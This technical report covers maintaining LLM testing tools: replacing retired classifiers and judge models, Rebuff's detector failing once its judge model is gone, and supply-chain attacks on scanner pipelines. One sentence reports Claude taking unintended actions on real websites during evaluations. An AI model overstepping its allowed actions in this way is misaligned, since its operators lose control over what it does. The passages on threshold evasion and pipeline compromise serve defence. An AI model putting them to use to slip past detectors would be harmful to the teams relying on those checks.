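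No replacement for Perspective will give the same scores. *The Content Moderator's Dilemma* (2024) scored a set of tweets with several classifiers. Perspective's toxicity scores correlated at 0.85 with those of Detoxify, an open model, and at 0.72 with those of OpenAI's moderation service. The second comparison used the highest of OpenAI's category scores because the service has no general toxicity score.

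Even if a new classifier's scores correlate highly with Perspective's, a team can't assume its old threshold will still work, because correlation only measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together. If the new classifier always returned half of Perspective's score, the correlation would be 1, but a threshold of 0.5 would flag nothing. Researchers also disagree about what Perspective's scores mean. *The Content Moderator's Dilemma* treats a score as roughly the probability that a randomly chosen user would call the text toxic. Hartmann and colleagues reject that reading because Jigsaw adjusted the scores to a collection in which half the texts were toxic, unlike any real stream of comments.

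Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of each text, roughly 80 words of English, and its documentation didn't mention this limit. Language models often write much longer responses. A replacement classifier that processes the whole response will find toxic passages past that limit, so the reported toxicity can rise even if both classifiers score the same passage alike.

Hartmann and colleagues consider three kinds of replacement:

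| Replacement | Can a team pin it? | Main differences from Perspective |
|---|---|---|
| Detoxify | Yes, by keeping the downloaded model | Trained on Jigsaw's public data, so its idea of toxicity is similar; covers 7 languages instead of 18; rates swearing as toxic whatever its intent |
| OpenAI's moderation service | No, because the model behind the name `omni-moderation-latest` may change | Uses 13 fixed categories of harm |
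| Guard models such as Llama Guard | Yes, if the team keeps both the weights and the instructions | Takes its definition of harm from instructions that the user can edit |

They conclude that none of these combines reliable versioning with a clear account of what it measures. A single team can solve the versioning problem by storing an open model with its instructions and settings. Settling what the scorer should measure is harder, because a guard model written to catch dangerous instructions may pass an insult that Perspective would flag. OpenAI's service, like Perspective, can't be pinned to a version. OpenAI closed the service's predecessor, the `text-moderation` models, including the numbered version `text-moderation-007`, on 27 October 2025 after six months' notice.

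Perspective's closure removes one source of error. Some developers used it both to filter a model's training data and to grade the finished model. Hartmann and colleagues point out that it too often flagged African-American English and content about gay and transgender people. Filtering with it therefore removed harmless examples of both, and grading with the same tool couldn't reveal the loss.

### How long a hosted judge lasts

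Retirement dates for judge models are at least predictable. In *Deprecations*, OpenAI promises six months' notice before it withdraws a generally available model and three months for specialised variants, such as those for chat. It may withdraw preview models with about two weeks' notice. OpenAI can act faster for safety or legal reasons.

Under these rules, OpenAI set 23 October 2026 as the last day for GPT-3.5 Turbo and the remaining versions of GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo. The August 2025 version of GPT-5 shuts down on 11 December 2026, about 16 months after the date in its name. The table compares this version with other models whose names contain a full date.

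| Model | Date in its name | Shutdown date | Months between |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 9 April 2024 | 23 October 2026 | 30 |
| GPT-4o, first version | 13 May 2024 | 23 October 2026 | 29 |
| o1 | 17 December 2024 | 23 October 2026 | 22 |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 11 December 2026 | 20 |
| o4-mini | 16 April 2025 | 23 October 2026 | 18 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 11 December 2026 | 16 |

Model lifetimes seem to be getting shorter, but the table may exaggerate the trend. It includes only models that OpenAI has decided to retire, so any model from late 2025 in the table must have had a short lifetime. Still, a team that pins a hosted judge should plan to replace it within one and a half to two and a half years.

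The recommended replacement may not last long either. When OpenAI closed an early version of GPT-4 on 26 March 2026, it suggested GPT-5 or GPT-4.1. A team that switched to the pinned August 2025 version of GPT-5 then has to move again after eight and a half months. OpenAI closed `chatgpt-4o-latest` on 17 February and recommended `gpt-5.1-chat-latest`, which it closed just over five months later, on 23 July. Each move interrupts the history of scores, so a recent, generally available model is a better choice of judge than a chat variant or a preview.

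The GPT-5 shutdown date also affects test writing, because Promptfoo uses GPT-5 to write tests by default. OpenAI's notice lists the full dated model name, not `gpt-5`. After 11 December, requests for `gpt-5` may fail, or they may reach a newer model and change the test prompts without an error. A team can avoid this uncertainty by setting the model explicitly.

Teams that trained their own judge on OpenAI's service lose more. A fine-tuned model (one given further training on the customer's examples) runs only as long as its base model, so judges built on GPT-3.5 Turbo or GPT-4 were due to end on 23 October as well. OpenAI is also closing the training service in stages, and from 6 January 2027 even active customers won't be able to start new training. Teams keep their labelled examples, which they can use to train an open model or to check the next judge.

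Six months is enough time to run the old and new judges on the same saved responses and on the control set. After the shutdown, only the old judge's stored verdicts remain. In some cases, OpenAI sells dedicated capacity that keeps a retired model available for one customer. Others who need the same judge for many years will have to run an open model themselves and pay for the hardware.

### Rebuff without its judge

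Rebuff shows how a retired model affects a tool that nobody maintains. PyPI still offers version 0.1.1, which uses `gpt-3.5-turbo` unless the user names another model. OpenAI's shutdown date for that model name came 17 months after Protect AI archived the project, so nobody was left to change the default. Installation still succeeds because it doesn't involve OpenAI, and the fault appears only when Rebuff sends the model a prompt to grade.

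In November 2023, *ValidationError* (Tizzzzy, 2023) reported that Rebuff had stopped with an error because it had no score from the model. A Rebuff contributor reproduced the error with a prompt that contained fake grading instructions and asked the model to explain its reasoning before giving a score. The model replied with a short paragraph that ended with a score of 0.0. Rebuff could read only a bare number, so it raised an error instead of returning a verdict.

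That was the older, hosted version of Rebuff, and version 0.1.1 calls OpenAI through different code. An error is still the most likely result, because OpenAI's library normally raises one when a request fails, but Rebuff's code could catch the error and continue without the judge. Anyone who still runs Rebuff can check by sending it one known attack and one harmless prompt.

The outcome also depends on how the program that calls Rebuff handles errors. Suppose a team tests it with 100 attacks and 100 harmless prompts. While the judge works, Rebuff stops 70 attacks, including 25 that only the judge detects. Then OpenAI retires the judge's model. If the program ignores the error and uses Rebuff's other checks, it stops 45 attacks. If it treats every error as a detected attack, it stops all 200 prompts. A test with only attacks would then show a 100% detection rate without revealing that harmless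 prompts were also blocked.

OpenAI's Guardrails library, which adds similar checks to applications, at least lets its users choose between two modes for handling a check that fails to run. For a test, the safest approach is to count such failures separately and stop the run if there are more than a few.

Users can specify a newer model without editing Rebuff's code, but they must then recheck the threshold, as they would with a new guard model. A comparable detector from Guardrails AI rejects prompts that a model scores above 0.8 by default, so it would let through any attack that a replacement model scored at 0.75.

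### OpenAI's Evals platform

A complete harness can also be a hosted service. On OpenAI's Evals platform, users uploaded test data, chose graders and ran tests from a web page or through an API. In an example from OpenAI's guide, with a sample run from March 2025, a model sorts IT support requests into hardware, software and other, and a grader compares each answer with a human label. In October 2025, OpenAI presented Evals as part of AgentKit, a set of products for building AI agents. Eight months later, it announced the end of Evals and of AgentKit's Agent Builder, according to mcp.directory's *OpenAI is winding down Agent Builder and Evals*.

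OpenAI gave notice on 3 June 2026 that existing tests would become read-only on 31 October and that the web page and API would shut down on 30 November. OpenAI's guide describes the shutdown as planned and doesn't confirm that it happened, so a team with data still on the platform could try logging in before giving the data up. Anyone who wanted to run the same test on the old and new systems probably had to do so before 31 October, since a read-only platform is unlikely to accept new runs.

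OpenAI also planned to close its store of reusable prompts on 30 November. A team that kept both its prompts and its tests on OpenAI's website therefore had to move both at once.

OpenAI (2026) recommends moving the tests to Promptfoo, which it had agreed to buy in March. In OpenAI's migration guide, users rebuild each test by hand in a Promptfoo configuration file and rerun it. Some features have no direct equivalent. For example, OpenAI's *Evaluate external models* describes testing certain models from other companies without accounts there, while the process in the migration guide requires a key from the model's provider.

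| Part of the old test | What happens to it in the move |
|---|---|
| Prompts and test data | The team copies them into the configuration file |
| Graders | The team rebuilds them as Promptfoo "assertions" |
| Similarity scores | They may differ between the two systems, so thresholds need checking |
| Judge models | The team has to validate them again before using them to detect regressions |
| Tools, agents and custom connections | The team may have to set them up separately |
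| Past runs | They stay separate from Promptfoo's new runs |

In *Deprecation notice*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, cboisen wrote that the migration guide mentioned a button for exporting a test as a ready-to-run Promptfoo configuration, but that the button wasn't there. The existing export seemed to produce only a JSONL file, a text file with one record per line. Another participant explained that such a file contains the results of a finished run but not enough information to repeat it, and that some types of test couldn't be exported as a configuration. The guide now states that the manual method doesn't need an export feature.

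Rebuilding a small test by hand, like the one with the support requests, takes little time. It is much more work for a team with hundreds of tests and several judges, and a copying mistake can change a score without causing an error. The team gains control of its test definitions, which it can store and version with its own code, but any hosted judges the new tests use can still change or close.

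The exported results are worth keeping even though Promptfoo can't rerun them. If the file includes the old responses, a team can regrade them with the rebuilt graders and count how many verdicts change.

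## Security risks that the testing tools bring into a pipeline

A scanner in a CI pipeline is worth attacking because of the keys in the pipeline. The scanner needs one for the system it tests and often another for the judge model, and the pipeline may also hold keys for cloud accounts or for publishing software. Scanners also install a lot of other people's code. Version 0.14.1 of garak, the scanner by Derczynski and colleagues, lists 58 dependencies, and many of those have dependencies of their own. Some scanners download model files too. All of this runs automatically, usually with nobody watching.

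### A compromised dependency

LiteLLM is a Python library that gives programs a single interface to more than 100 language models, so it suits tools that test models from several providers. Attackers compromised it twice in 2026.

The March attack began with another security tool, Trivy, which checks software for known vulnerabilities. According to Akamai, a group called TeamPCP took over Trivy's component for CI pipelines on 19 March. LiteLLM's developers used Trivy to check their code. Dora and Berenstein (2026), in *LiteLLM supply chain compromise*, explain that LiteLLM's pipeline always fetched the latest Trivy release and gave it access to every secret, including the token for publishing on PyPI, which Trivy did not need.

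On 24 March the attackers used the stolen credentials to publish LiteLLM 1.82.7 and, 13 minutes later, 1.82.8. Both versions collected cloud keys, SSH keys and other secrets and sent them to the attackers. According to FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack*, the code in 1.82.7 ran only when a program loaded LiteLLM's proxy server, but the code in 1.82.8 ran whenever Python started, even during installation. The malware could therefore steal a pipeline's keys before any tests ran. An engineer at FutureSearch found the malware because a bug made it start more and more copies of itself until his computer ran out of memory. Without that bug, the theft might have gone on for longer.

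Accounts of the exposure differ. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says the versions were available for about 40 minutes, and FutureSearch counted 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours 32 minutes and more than 119,000 downloads. PyPI runs the index, so its figures are probably the most reliable, though downloads overstate the number of users. A team checking its logs should use the widest window, 10:39 to 16:00 UTC, which is the period LiteLLM asks users to check for installations.

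PyPI estimates that 40–50% of LiteLLM installations were unpinned and took whatever version was newest. It compared the malicious downloads, about 780 a minute, with LiteLLM's usual 1,700 or so. Frequent testing increased the danger for these users. A pipeline that installed the newest version once a day, at a random time, had a chance of 152/1,440, or 10.6%, of hitting the window. With 20 runs spread randomly over the day, the chance was

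1 − (1 − 0.106)²⁰ ≈ 89%.

Many of the people at risk had not chosen LiteLLM but used packages that depend on it. FutureSearch found 2,337 PyPI packages that depend on it directly, of which 2,054 (88%) allowed the malicious versions. The dependents included evaluation tools. Dora and Berenstein, who work at Giskard, warned that users could have received LiteLLM with `giskard[llm]`, `giskard-agents` or `giskard-checks`. Giskard's commercial service had pinned a safe version. LangWatch, another evaluation tool, uses LiteLLM to run its evaluators, but its lock files kept the malicious versions out. Comet's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* lists the evaluation tool Opik as a direct dependent. Garak 0.14.1 also lists LiteLLM as a dependency, though this doesn't show that any garak user installed a malicious version.

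Jensen and Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, trace the October attack to a mistake on 27 May, when a file containing the master key to an internal system reached a public repository. LiteLLM's staff removed the file but never revoked the key. On 10 October an attacker used it to enter the system and found a token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation. The attacker used that token to steal two engineers' tokens and redirect the release process to a malicious repository.

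LiteLLM releases normally needed approval from an account tied to a device in the company's office. That week, the company had relaxed the rule so that any two engineers could start and approve a release. The attacker used one stolen token to start the release and another to approve it. Jensen and Wang concede that the owner's token would have been enough to remove the approval rule anyway.

The malicious version, 1.107.0, was on PyPI from about 11:40 to 13:23 UTC on 21 October. Cornelißen (2026), in *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer*, reports that the Docker tags `latest` and `main-stable` also pointed to malicious images, for about an hour longer. In March, users of LiteLLM's official Docker image had been safe because the image pinned its dependencies. Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, cites the security company Wiz's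 estimate of 49,000 downloads. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing which AI models could be reached with stolen Amazon logins. Wiz calls this pattern "LLMjacking", in which criminals run models on a victim's account at the victim's expense.

FutureSearch argued after the March attack that Trusted Publishing would have prevented it. That is probably right, because the attackers uploaded the packages directly with a stolen token. LiteLLM then adopted Trusted Publishing, but in October the attacker controlled the official pipeline, which built, signed and published the malware. A valid signature shows that a package came from the expected pipeline, but the package can still contain malicious code.

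### A compromised CI action

Teams often build GitHub pipelines from "actions", ready-made steps that other people publish. One popular action, tj-actions/changed-files, lists the files that a code change affects. A team might use it to rerun only the tests for edited prompts.

Users usually select an action by a tag such as `v45`, and whoever controls the repository can move a tag to different code. According to SIRP's *CVE-2025-30066 on CISA KEV*, an attacker did this on 14 and 15 March 2025 with the tags from v1 to v45.0.7. Pipelines that used any of these tags ran the malicious code, which exposed their secrets in the logs. The American cybersecurity agency CISA (2025) says these secrets included access keys, GitHub tokens and private encryption keys, and gives v46.0.1 as the fixed version. CISA suspects that the attack began with another compromised action, reviewdog/action-setup.

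A year later TeamPCP used the same method on Trivy and replaced 76 of its action's 77 version tags, so choosing an older version by its tag gave little protection. A team can instead pin an action to a commit. The commit's identifier is calculated from its contents, so an attacker can't make the same identifier point to different code. However, a pinned action may still download something else when it runs.

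### A model name with a new owner

On Hugging Face, a model's name consists of its publisher's account name and a name for the model. When a publisher deletes its account, anyone can re-register the account name. Saraf and Balassiano (2025) showed in *Model Namespace Reuse* how an attacker could do this to replace a model that other people's programs still download by name.

If the publisher deletes the account, downloads fail until somebody takes over the name, so users may notice the interruption. A transfer is harder to spot. Suppose one company buys another, moves the models to its own account and deletes the old account. Hugging Face redirects requests from the old names to the new ones, so programs keep working. If an attacker then registers the old account name and uploads a model under its old name, the redirect ends and programs receive the attacker's model without any interruption.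 This could realistically happen to guard models, since several makers of testing tools have changed hands in the past three years.

Saraf and Balassiano of Palo Alto Networks tested the method on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, cloud platforms that still offered models whose publishers had left Hugging Face. The researchers registered abandoned names, uploaded models containing their own code, and gained access to the environments where the platforms ran them. They then removed the code. They also found thousands of open-source repositories that referred to names anyone could claim. Google learned of the problem in February 2025 and now checks daily for models without an owner. Saraf and Balassiano report no criminal use of the method.

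Their main advice is to pin each model to a specific commit. If someone else takes over the model's name and the new repository doesn't contain that commit, the download fails. For sensitive systems, they recommend scanning the model and keeping a private copy. Package names on PyPI need similar care, as the confusingly named successors to LLM Guard show.

### Model files that run code

Saraf and Balassiano's demonstration worked because some older file formats can store instructions alongside a model's weights, and a computer may execute those instructions when it opens the file. Hive Security recommends using safetensors, a format that by design can't execute code, and giving extra scrutiny to any model that isn't available in it. For older files, PyTorch has a setting that restricts loading to the weights.

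The software that loads a model file can also have flaws. Unit 42, the research group at Palo Alto Networks, describes vulnerabilities in NVIDIA's NeMo, an image tool called FlexTok and a Salesforce library. NVIDIA rated its flaw as high severity and fixed it in NeMo 2.3.2. FlexTok's developers fixed theirs in June 2025, and Salesforce did so on 31 July. These were researchers' discoveries, not thefts from users, but they matter for any pipeline that loads a new guard model as soon as someone publishes it. A team should try an unfamiliar model on a machine without keys before adding it to the pipeline.

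### Risks in the tools' own design

A testing tool can create security risks even when none of its components is compromised. Tencent's A.I.G (AI-Infra-Guard) is a scanner with a web interface that tests AI services, agents and models. According to AppSec Santa, the project's README warns that the default installation has no authentication and shouldn't be exposed on a public network. Anyone who can reach the page can presumably start scans, and perhaps use any model keys the team has stored there. A team can address this by running the tool on a private network or putting a separate login in front of it.

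Other tools send material to outside companies. A cloud service like Promptfoo's needs a description of an application to write attacks that fit it. If a test makes a chatbot reveal a customer's record, a hosted judge receives that record too. Teams can avoid sending real records by filling the test system with invented data.

API keys can also leak through logs. In March 2026 LiteLLM reported a bug that could copy keys into spending logs and traces when a custom guardrail returned the full request. Anyone with access to those records could read the keys.

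Testing agents carries a further risk because the agent being tested can take actions. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations, which is a good reason to restrict network access during these tests.

### Defences for each route

| Risk | Main defence | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Compromised dependency | A lock file with hashes, and a delay before installing new releases | The team may lock a version that is already malicious |
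| Compromised CI action | Pinning the action to a commit | The action may download other code when it runs |
| Model name with a new owner | Pinning the model to a commit, or keeping a private copy | The saved model may have been unsafe from the start |
| Model file that runs code | Safetensors files and an up-to-date loading library | The library may have an undiscovered flaw |
| Stolen key | Short-lived keys, spending limits and isolated runners | The attacker can use the key until it expires or reaches its limit |
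| Exposed web interface | A private network or a separate login | Someone inside the network may misuse it |

A lock file lists the exact version of every package, including the dependencies of dependencies. It should also contain a hash of each file, so that the installer rejects any file that doesn't match. PyPI warns that the common command `pip freeze` records only names and versions. Until recently, leaving out the hashes left a gap, because someone with a publisher's token could add a new file to an old release. Willison quotes PyPI's July 2026 announcement that it now rejects new files for releases more than 14 days old. PyPI knew of no case of anyone exploiting this gap.

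The Python Developer Tooling Handbook notes that hashes wouldn't have caught the March attack, since the malicious LiteLLM versions were valid uploads with valid hashes. FutureSearch found that lock files did protect their users. Both are right, because a team that had created its lock file before 24 March kept its old version, while one that updated the file during the attack would have recorded the malware's hash and continued to install it. A lock file protects only the team's own builds. A scanner's developers may use one, but people who install the scanner from PyPI still get whatever versions its published requirements allow.

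Short-lived keys reduce the value of a theft. The key that LiteLLM exposed in May still worked 136 days later. If a pipeline receives a new cloud credential for each run and the credential expires after an hour, an attacker who first tries it several hours later can't use it. Many model providers issue keys that last until someone revokes them, so a spending limit matters more for those keys. If a nightly scan costs $40, a separate key with a limit of $60 a day leaves room for a larger run and stops a thief from spending more than that each day. A separate key also makes unusual spending easier to notice, and the team can revoke it without stopping other systems.

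Isolating a scanner's *runner*, the machine that executes the pipeline's steps, limits which keys malware can find. The scanner needs access to the target and its scorer, so its runner shouldn't also hold the keys for publishing the product. Adding the model key only after installation isn't enough, because malware like that in LiteLLM 1.82.8 starts with every Python program and would run again once the key was there. A firewall that permits connections only to the necessary services gives better protection. The March malware sent its data to addresses that resembled those of LiteLLM and the security company Checkmarx. A person skimming a log might overlook such addresses, but the firewall would block them.

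### Pinning and security fixes

Pinning a dependency blocks security fixes as well as malicious updates. After the March attack, LiteLLM advised affected users to pin version 1.82.6 or earlier until it had verified a later release. In June the vulnerability database OSV (2026) published a notice of a flaw in LiteLLM's proxy, fixed in version 1.84.0. A team that had followed the March advice and never updated the pin would have missed the fix. The flaw probably posed little risk to scanners that use LiteLLM only to call models, but someone had to read the notice to know that.

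PyPI recommends a compromise called a dependency cooldown, in which the installer ignores any version published within, say, the last three days. This would have kept out all three malicious LiteLLM versions, since each disappeared from PyPI within hours. But a cooldown delays urgent fixes too, so the update services Dependabot and Renovate skip it for security updates by default, and users of the installers pip and uv can override it by hand.

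A cooldown works only if somebody discovers the malware during the wait. In March, PyPI received 13 reports from users, and FutureSearch's engineer found the problem by accident after installing the package. If everyone waited three days, there would be fewer accidental discoveries like this. Security researchers also scan new packages without installing them in real systems, and PyPI relies on them for many of its reports, so waiting should still help, though less against malware that stays inactive for a week.

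How long a team can wait to install a security fix depends on who can reach the software. A scanner that runs for an hour on an isolated machine gives outsiders few chances to exploit an old flaw, so a three-day delay adds little risk, although the target's responses can still carry hostile text into the scanner. A filter or gateway in front of real users is reachable all day and needs its fixes sooner. A team that pins its scanner to keep scores stable can often still update a vulnerable supporting library separately, if it rescores its control set afterwards.

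## How to judge whether a project is maintained

Before building tests on a tool, a team needs to know whether anyone still maintains it, because someone has to write its security fixes. An open repository is weak evidence of maintenance, as Rebuff's case showed. Users have to judge from indirect signs, such as how often the developers change and release the code, whether they answer questions, and who pays for the work.

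### What each signal measures

The easiest sign to check is a recent commit. OpenSSF Scorecard, a program from the Open Source Security Foundation, rates repositories from 0 to 10 on security practices and includes a check called "Maintained". According to its documentation, an archived project gets the lowest score, and a project with at least one commit a week over the previous 90 days gets the highest. Activity on issues by the project's owners, members or collaborators earns a partial score. The check can't assess projects less than 90 days old.

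OpenSSF Scorecard's maintenance score seems to be roughly proportional to the number of recent commits. In an older sample result, a project with two commits in 90 days gets 1 out of 10. Full marks require one commit a week, or almost 13 in 90 days, so two commits are about 15% of the number needed.

Scorecard's maintenance check measures activity, not safety. In a January 2026 Scorecard report reproduced by Tsakpinis, Ergülec and colleagues (2026), NumPy, a Python library for numerical work, scores 10 for maintenance but 0 on the check for known, unfixed vulnerabilities.

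There is also no agreed limit on how long a pause may last. MITRE's Hipcheck, another automated checker, measures only the time since the latest commit. By default it allows 71 weeks, more than five times Scorecard's 90 days.

Most users install released packages rather than the latest code, so releases matter more to them than commits. The *Starter Project Health Metrics Model* from CHAOSS, a project that defines standard measures of open-source health, recommends counting every release, including the smallest, because urgent security fixes usually come out between larger releases. But *CHAOSS metrics in 2026* (2026) points out that a high count can also come from a pipeline that publishes a new version after every automatic library update. Developers who deliberately wait before adopting new libraries can also have a low count.

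The starter model measures responsiveness in two ways. Time to First Response is how long a reporter or contributor waits for an answer from a human. The Change Request Closure Ratio compares the number of proposed code changes that are open with the number the maintainers have closed. VMware, where the model originated, had a guideline that a human should answer every proposed change within two business days.

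Coding agents have made both measures harder to interpret. If a project that used to get 20 issues a month now gets 200, many of them written by models, its response time rises even though the maintainers work as hard as before. A project that lets a language model post the first reply has a response time of seconds. CHAOSS asks users to exclude bots, but *CHAOSS metrics in 2026* notes that this works only when the bots are labeled, and many agents post from ordinary accounts.

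The number of people a project depends on has its own measure. CHAOSS's *Contributor Absence Factor* is the smallest number of people who together made half of all contributions. With the contributors' totals in descending order, c₁ ≥ c₂ ≥ …, it is the smallest *k* for which

c₁ + c₂ + … + cₖ ≥ ½ (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ).

The contributor absence factor is the smallest number of people who together made at least half of a project's contributions. In CHAOSS's example, eight people made 1,000, 433, 343, 332, 202, 90, 42 and 33 contributions, so half of the total is 1,237.5. The first person made fewer than that, but the first two together made 1,433, so the factor is 2. An example check in *Contributor Absence Factor*, from openCode, a German public-sector code platform, requires a factor of at least 2 over six months.

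The factor can't distinguish an active maintainer from one who has left. A maintainer may set the repository to automatically accept updates that pass its checks and then leave, and the commit history will still show that person's name. *CHAOSS metrics in 2026* describes this case and argues that users need to detect an absence of judgement, which no count of events can show.

A project can also lose ten developers at once if they all work for one company. Tidelift, a company that pays open-source maintainers, reports research in which changing jobs was the strongest predictor that a contributor would stop (*Bus factor, boss factor and the economics of disappearing maintainers*). CHAOSS's *Elephant Factor* therefore counts companies instead of people. By its definition, a low value is the risky one because it means that few companies do most of the work, although the metric's page describes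 a high value as risky. Scorecard has a similar check, which gives full marks only if people from at least three companies each made five or more of the last 30 commits. It takes the company from GitHub profiles, where many people leave that field empty.

The last two signals are promises by the developers. In a deprecation policy, like PyRIT's, they promise to warn users before removing a feature. By listing a security contact, they promise that somebody will read vulnerability reports. Scorecard checks for a security policy file with a link or contact and some text about disclosure (OpenSSF Scorecard (2026)), but it doesn't test whether anyone replies. One past example of the developers keeping either promise, such as a feature they removed after a warning or a vulnerability they announced and fixed, is better evidence than the text.

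### How often popular projects lose their core developers

Avelino, Constantinou and colleagues (2019), in *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects*, measured how often this happens. They took the 500 most-starred GitHub repositories in each of six programming languages and removed those that weren't software or had short or damaged histories. For each of the remaining 1,932, they identified the core developers, the smallest group who were the main authors of at least half the files. This group was one person in 57% of the projects and two people in another 25%.

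In 315 projects (16%), all the core developers had left at some point. Of these, 128 (41%) survived because one or more other people, usually just one, took over a large part of the code. 64% of these takeovers happened within a year and 23% in the second. 59% of the departures happened in the first two years of development, and most tools for testing language models are only slightly older than that.

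The 16% figure probably underestimates how often projects end. Avelino and colleagues excluded projects that already carried a notice saying they were unmaintained. They also counted a developer as gone only if that person's last commit came at least a year before the newest commit in the repository, so a project whose developers all stopped on the same day would not count as having lost any of them.

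Their results also show that a recent commit can be weak evidence that a project is maintained. The projects that didn't survive still received a median of 126 commits after their core developers had left, or 15% of all their commits. These came from minor contributors who never took over the main parts of the code.

Avelino and colleagues also tested several time limits for counting a core developer as gone. They looked at every gap between each developer's consecutive commits. The developer came back after each of these gaps, so with any limit shorter than the gap, they would have been wrongly counted as gone.

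| Time without a commit | Core developers wrongly declared gone at least once |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 62% |
| 6 months | 41% |
| 1 year | 18% |
| 1.5 years | 9% |
| 2 years | 5% |

A three-month limit is less strict for a whole project than for a single developer, since one developer can work while another is away. But most of the projects in the sample depended on one or two people, which means long pauses must be fairly common. *Myth* (2024) cites an earlier study of 18 projects in which every core developer took at least one break and 45% stopped for a year or more.

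Thirty-three developers who had taken over projects answered a survey. About half had done so because they used the software themselves, and the most common obstacles were lack of time and lack of access to the main repository. A few thought a company's backing made abandonment unlikely. LLM Guard and Rebuff are counterexamples, because the company that funded the work could also end it.

### The signals tested on LLM Guard and Rebuff

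GitHub stars are a poor guide to whether a project is maintained. LLM Guard had 1,665 on 13 May 2025, according to Ecosyste.ms, six days before its last release. By October 2026 it had about 3,200, as Cankurt reports, although the developers had published nothing since that release. The stars of garak, which NVIDIA still develops, also roughly doubled in that period. Rebuff had 1,270 stars just before Protect AI archived it and 1,389 seven months later, according to Good First Issue's *protectai/rebuff*. Dawn Foster, who created the CHAOSS starter model, says that popularity measures rarely give real insight into a project's health (FOSSlife's *4 Key Metrics for Measuring the Health of Your Open Source Project*).

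Several more serious signals would not have helped much either. The table uses Ecosyste.ms' records to compare the two archived projects, LLM Guard and Rebuff, with garak in May 2025. The commit counts are calculated from the shares that Ecosyste.ms publishes.

| May 2025 | LLM Guard | Rebuff | garak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commits by the most active person | 384 of 479 (80%) | 165 of 314 (53%) | 947 of 1,287 (74%) |
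| People with at least one commit | 16 | 12 | 28 |
| Open issues | 29 | 33 | 351 |
| Security policy file | Yes | No | Yes |
| Has moved to a new owner | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Later status | Archived July 2026 | Archived that month | Active in November 2026 |

In Rebuff, Garak and LLM Guard, one person had made more than half the commits, so each project had a Contributor Absence Factor of 1. Rebuff depended least on a single person, yet it ended first. Garak had about ten times as many open issues as the others, which reflects its number of users more than it reflects neglect. Rebuff was the only one without a security file and the only one that described itself as a prototype, but LLM Guard also ended even though it had a security file.

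A long gap in commits would have been a better warning. LLM Guard's last recorded update was on 15 December 2025, so a rule of "no commits for 90 days" would have flagged it on 15 March 2026, nearly four months before Protect AI archived it. Rebuff's last change was on 7 August 2024, so the same rule would have flagged it on 5 November 2024, a little over six months before it was archived. The rule is simpler than Scorecard's, which could still have awarded some points for activity on issues.

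How far ahead the warnings came depends on which changes count. sekaigate's *LLM*, a list of defensive tools, gives earlier dates of last activity, 3 September 2025 for LLM Guard and 25 January 2024 for Rebuff. With those dates, the warnings would have come about seven months ahead for LLM Guard and thirteen for Rebuff. The list probably records only the main branch and ignores work on side branches that never reached users. The main branch is the better one to watch because it is the version of the code from which developers normally make releases.

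The rule flagged both archived projects, but two cases are too few to show how accurate its predictions are. Even if the cases were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate would extend down to 16%. They weren't independent, because the same company owned and archived both. They were also included only because they had ended, so they provide no information on how often a project goes quiet for 90 days and then recovers.

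### Ratings that get it wrong

The date of a project's last update may be a better guide than someone else's verdict. The software agency dev.co rated LLM Guard's maintenance as "Active", with high confidence, on a page that gave its last update as 15 December 2025 and its latest release as unknown.

Beam, a project tracker, rated LLM Guard "dying" in its profile *protectai/llm-guard* when the last commit was eight months old. A later version of the profile rated it "stable", when the last commit was two months old. The later version almost certainly dates from after the project was archived, because it lists 461 forks, up from 388 in the earlier version and close to the 468 that Cankurt found in October 2026. The new commit may have been the notice that the project was over, in which case that notice improved the rating.

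A similar flaw affects measures of how up to date a team's own software is. A common one, the libyear, is the number of years between the release of the version a team has installed and the release of the newest version. A team using LLM Guard 0.3.16 is zero libyears behind and will stay there until someone publishes another version. A team two months behind on garak scores worse, at about 0.17. *CHAOSS metrics in 2026* warns that if someone acquires the right to publish under a dead package's name and uploads a new version, the measure will count users as behind, which encourages them to install it.

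### Ten tools on 9 November 2026

Agent Security Index's *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (2026) lists the activity of ten open-source testing tools, as recorded on one day. The last column below shows the number of days between each tool's latest commit and that date.

| Tool | Stars | Latest release on GitHub | Last commit | Days since |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promptfoo | 26,998 | 0.125.1, 25 October 2026 | 9 November 2026 | 0 |
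| garak | 9,967 | 0.17.1, 16 October 2026 | 6 November 2026 | 3 |
| A.I.G | 7,447 | 4.6.9, 5 November 2026 | 5 November 2026 | 4 |
| Giskard | 5,947 | giskard-agents 1.0.6, 25 October 2026 | 9 November 2026 | 0 |
| PyRIT | 4,777 | 1.1.0, 4 September 2026 | 9 November 2026 | 0 |
| Inspect | 3,209 | 0.3.288, 7 November 2026 | 9 November 2026 | 0 |
| DeepTeam | 3,093 | 1.0.9, 12 November 2025 | 23 October 2026 | 17 |
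| FuzzyAI | 1,603 | None | 6 February 2026 | 276 |
| promptmap | 1,294 | None | 1 December 2025 | 343 |
| AgentDojo | 1,008 | 0.1.35, 27 October 2025 | 2 June 2026 | 160 |

The 90-day rule flags the last three: FuzzyAI, a scanner that sends varied jailbreak prompts to a model; promptmap, which scans a single application for prompt injection; and AgentDojo, a research benchmark for attacks on agents. None is known to be archived, so all three count as false alarms for now, though the owners of FuzzyAI and promptmap may have stopped maintaining them without announcing it.

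The next table shows that a longer limit raises fewer alarms but gives less warning. The table uses the later dates of last activity for LLM Guard and Rebuff.

| Time allowed without a commit | Warning for LLM Guard | Warning for Rebuff | Flagged on 9 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 116 days before archiving | 192 days before archiving | AgentDojo, FuzzyAI, promptmap |
| 180 days | 26 days before | 102 days before | FuzzyAI, promptmap |
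| 1 year | None | None | None |
| 71 weeks (Hipcheck's default) | None | None | None |

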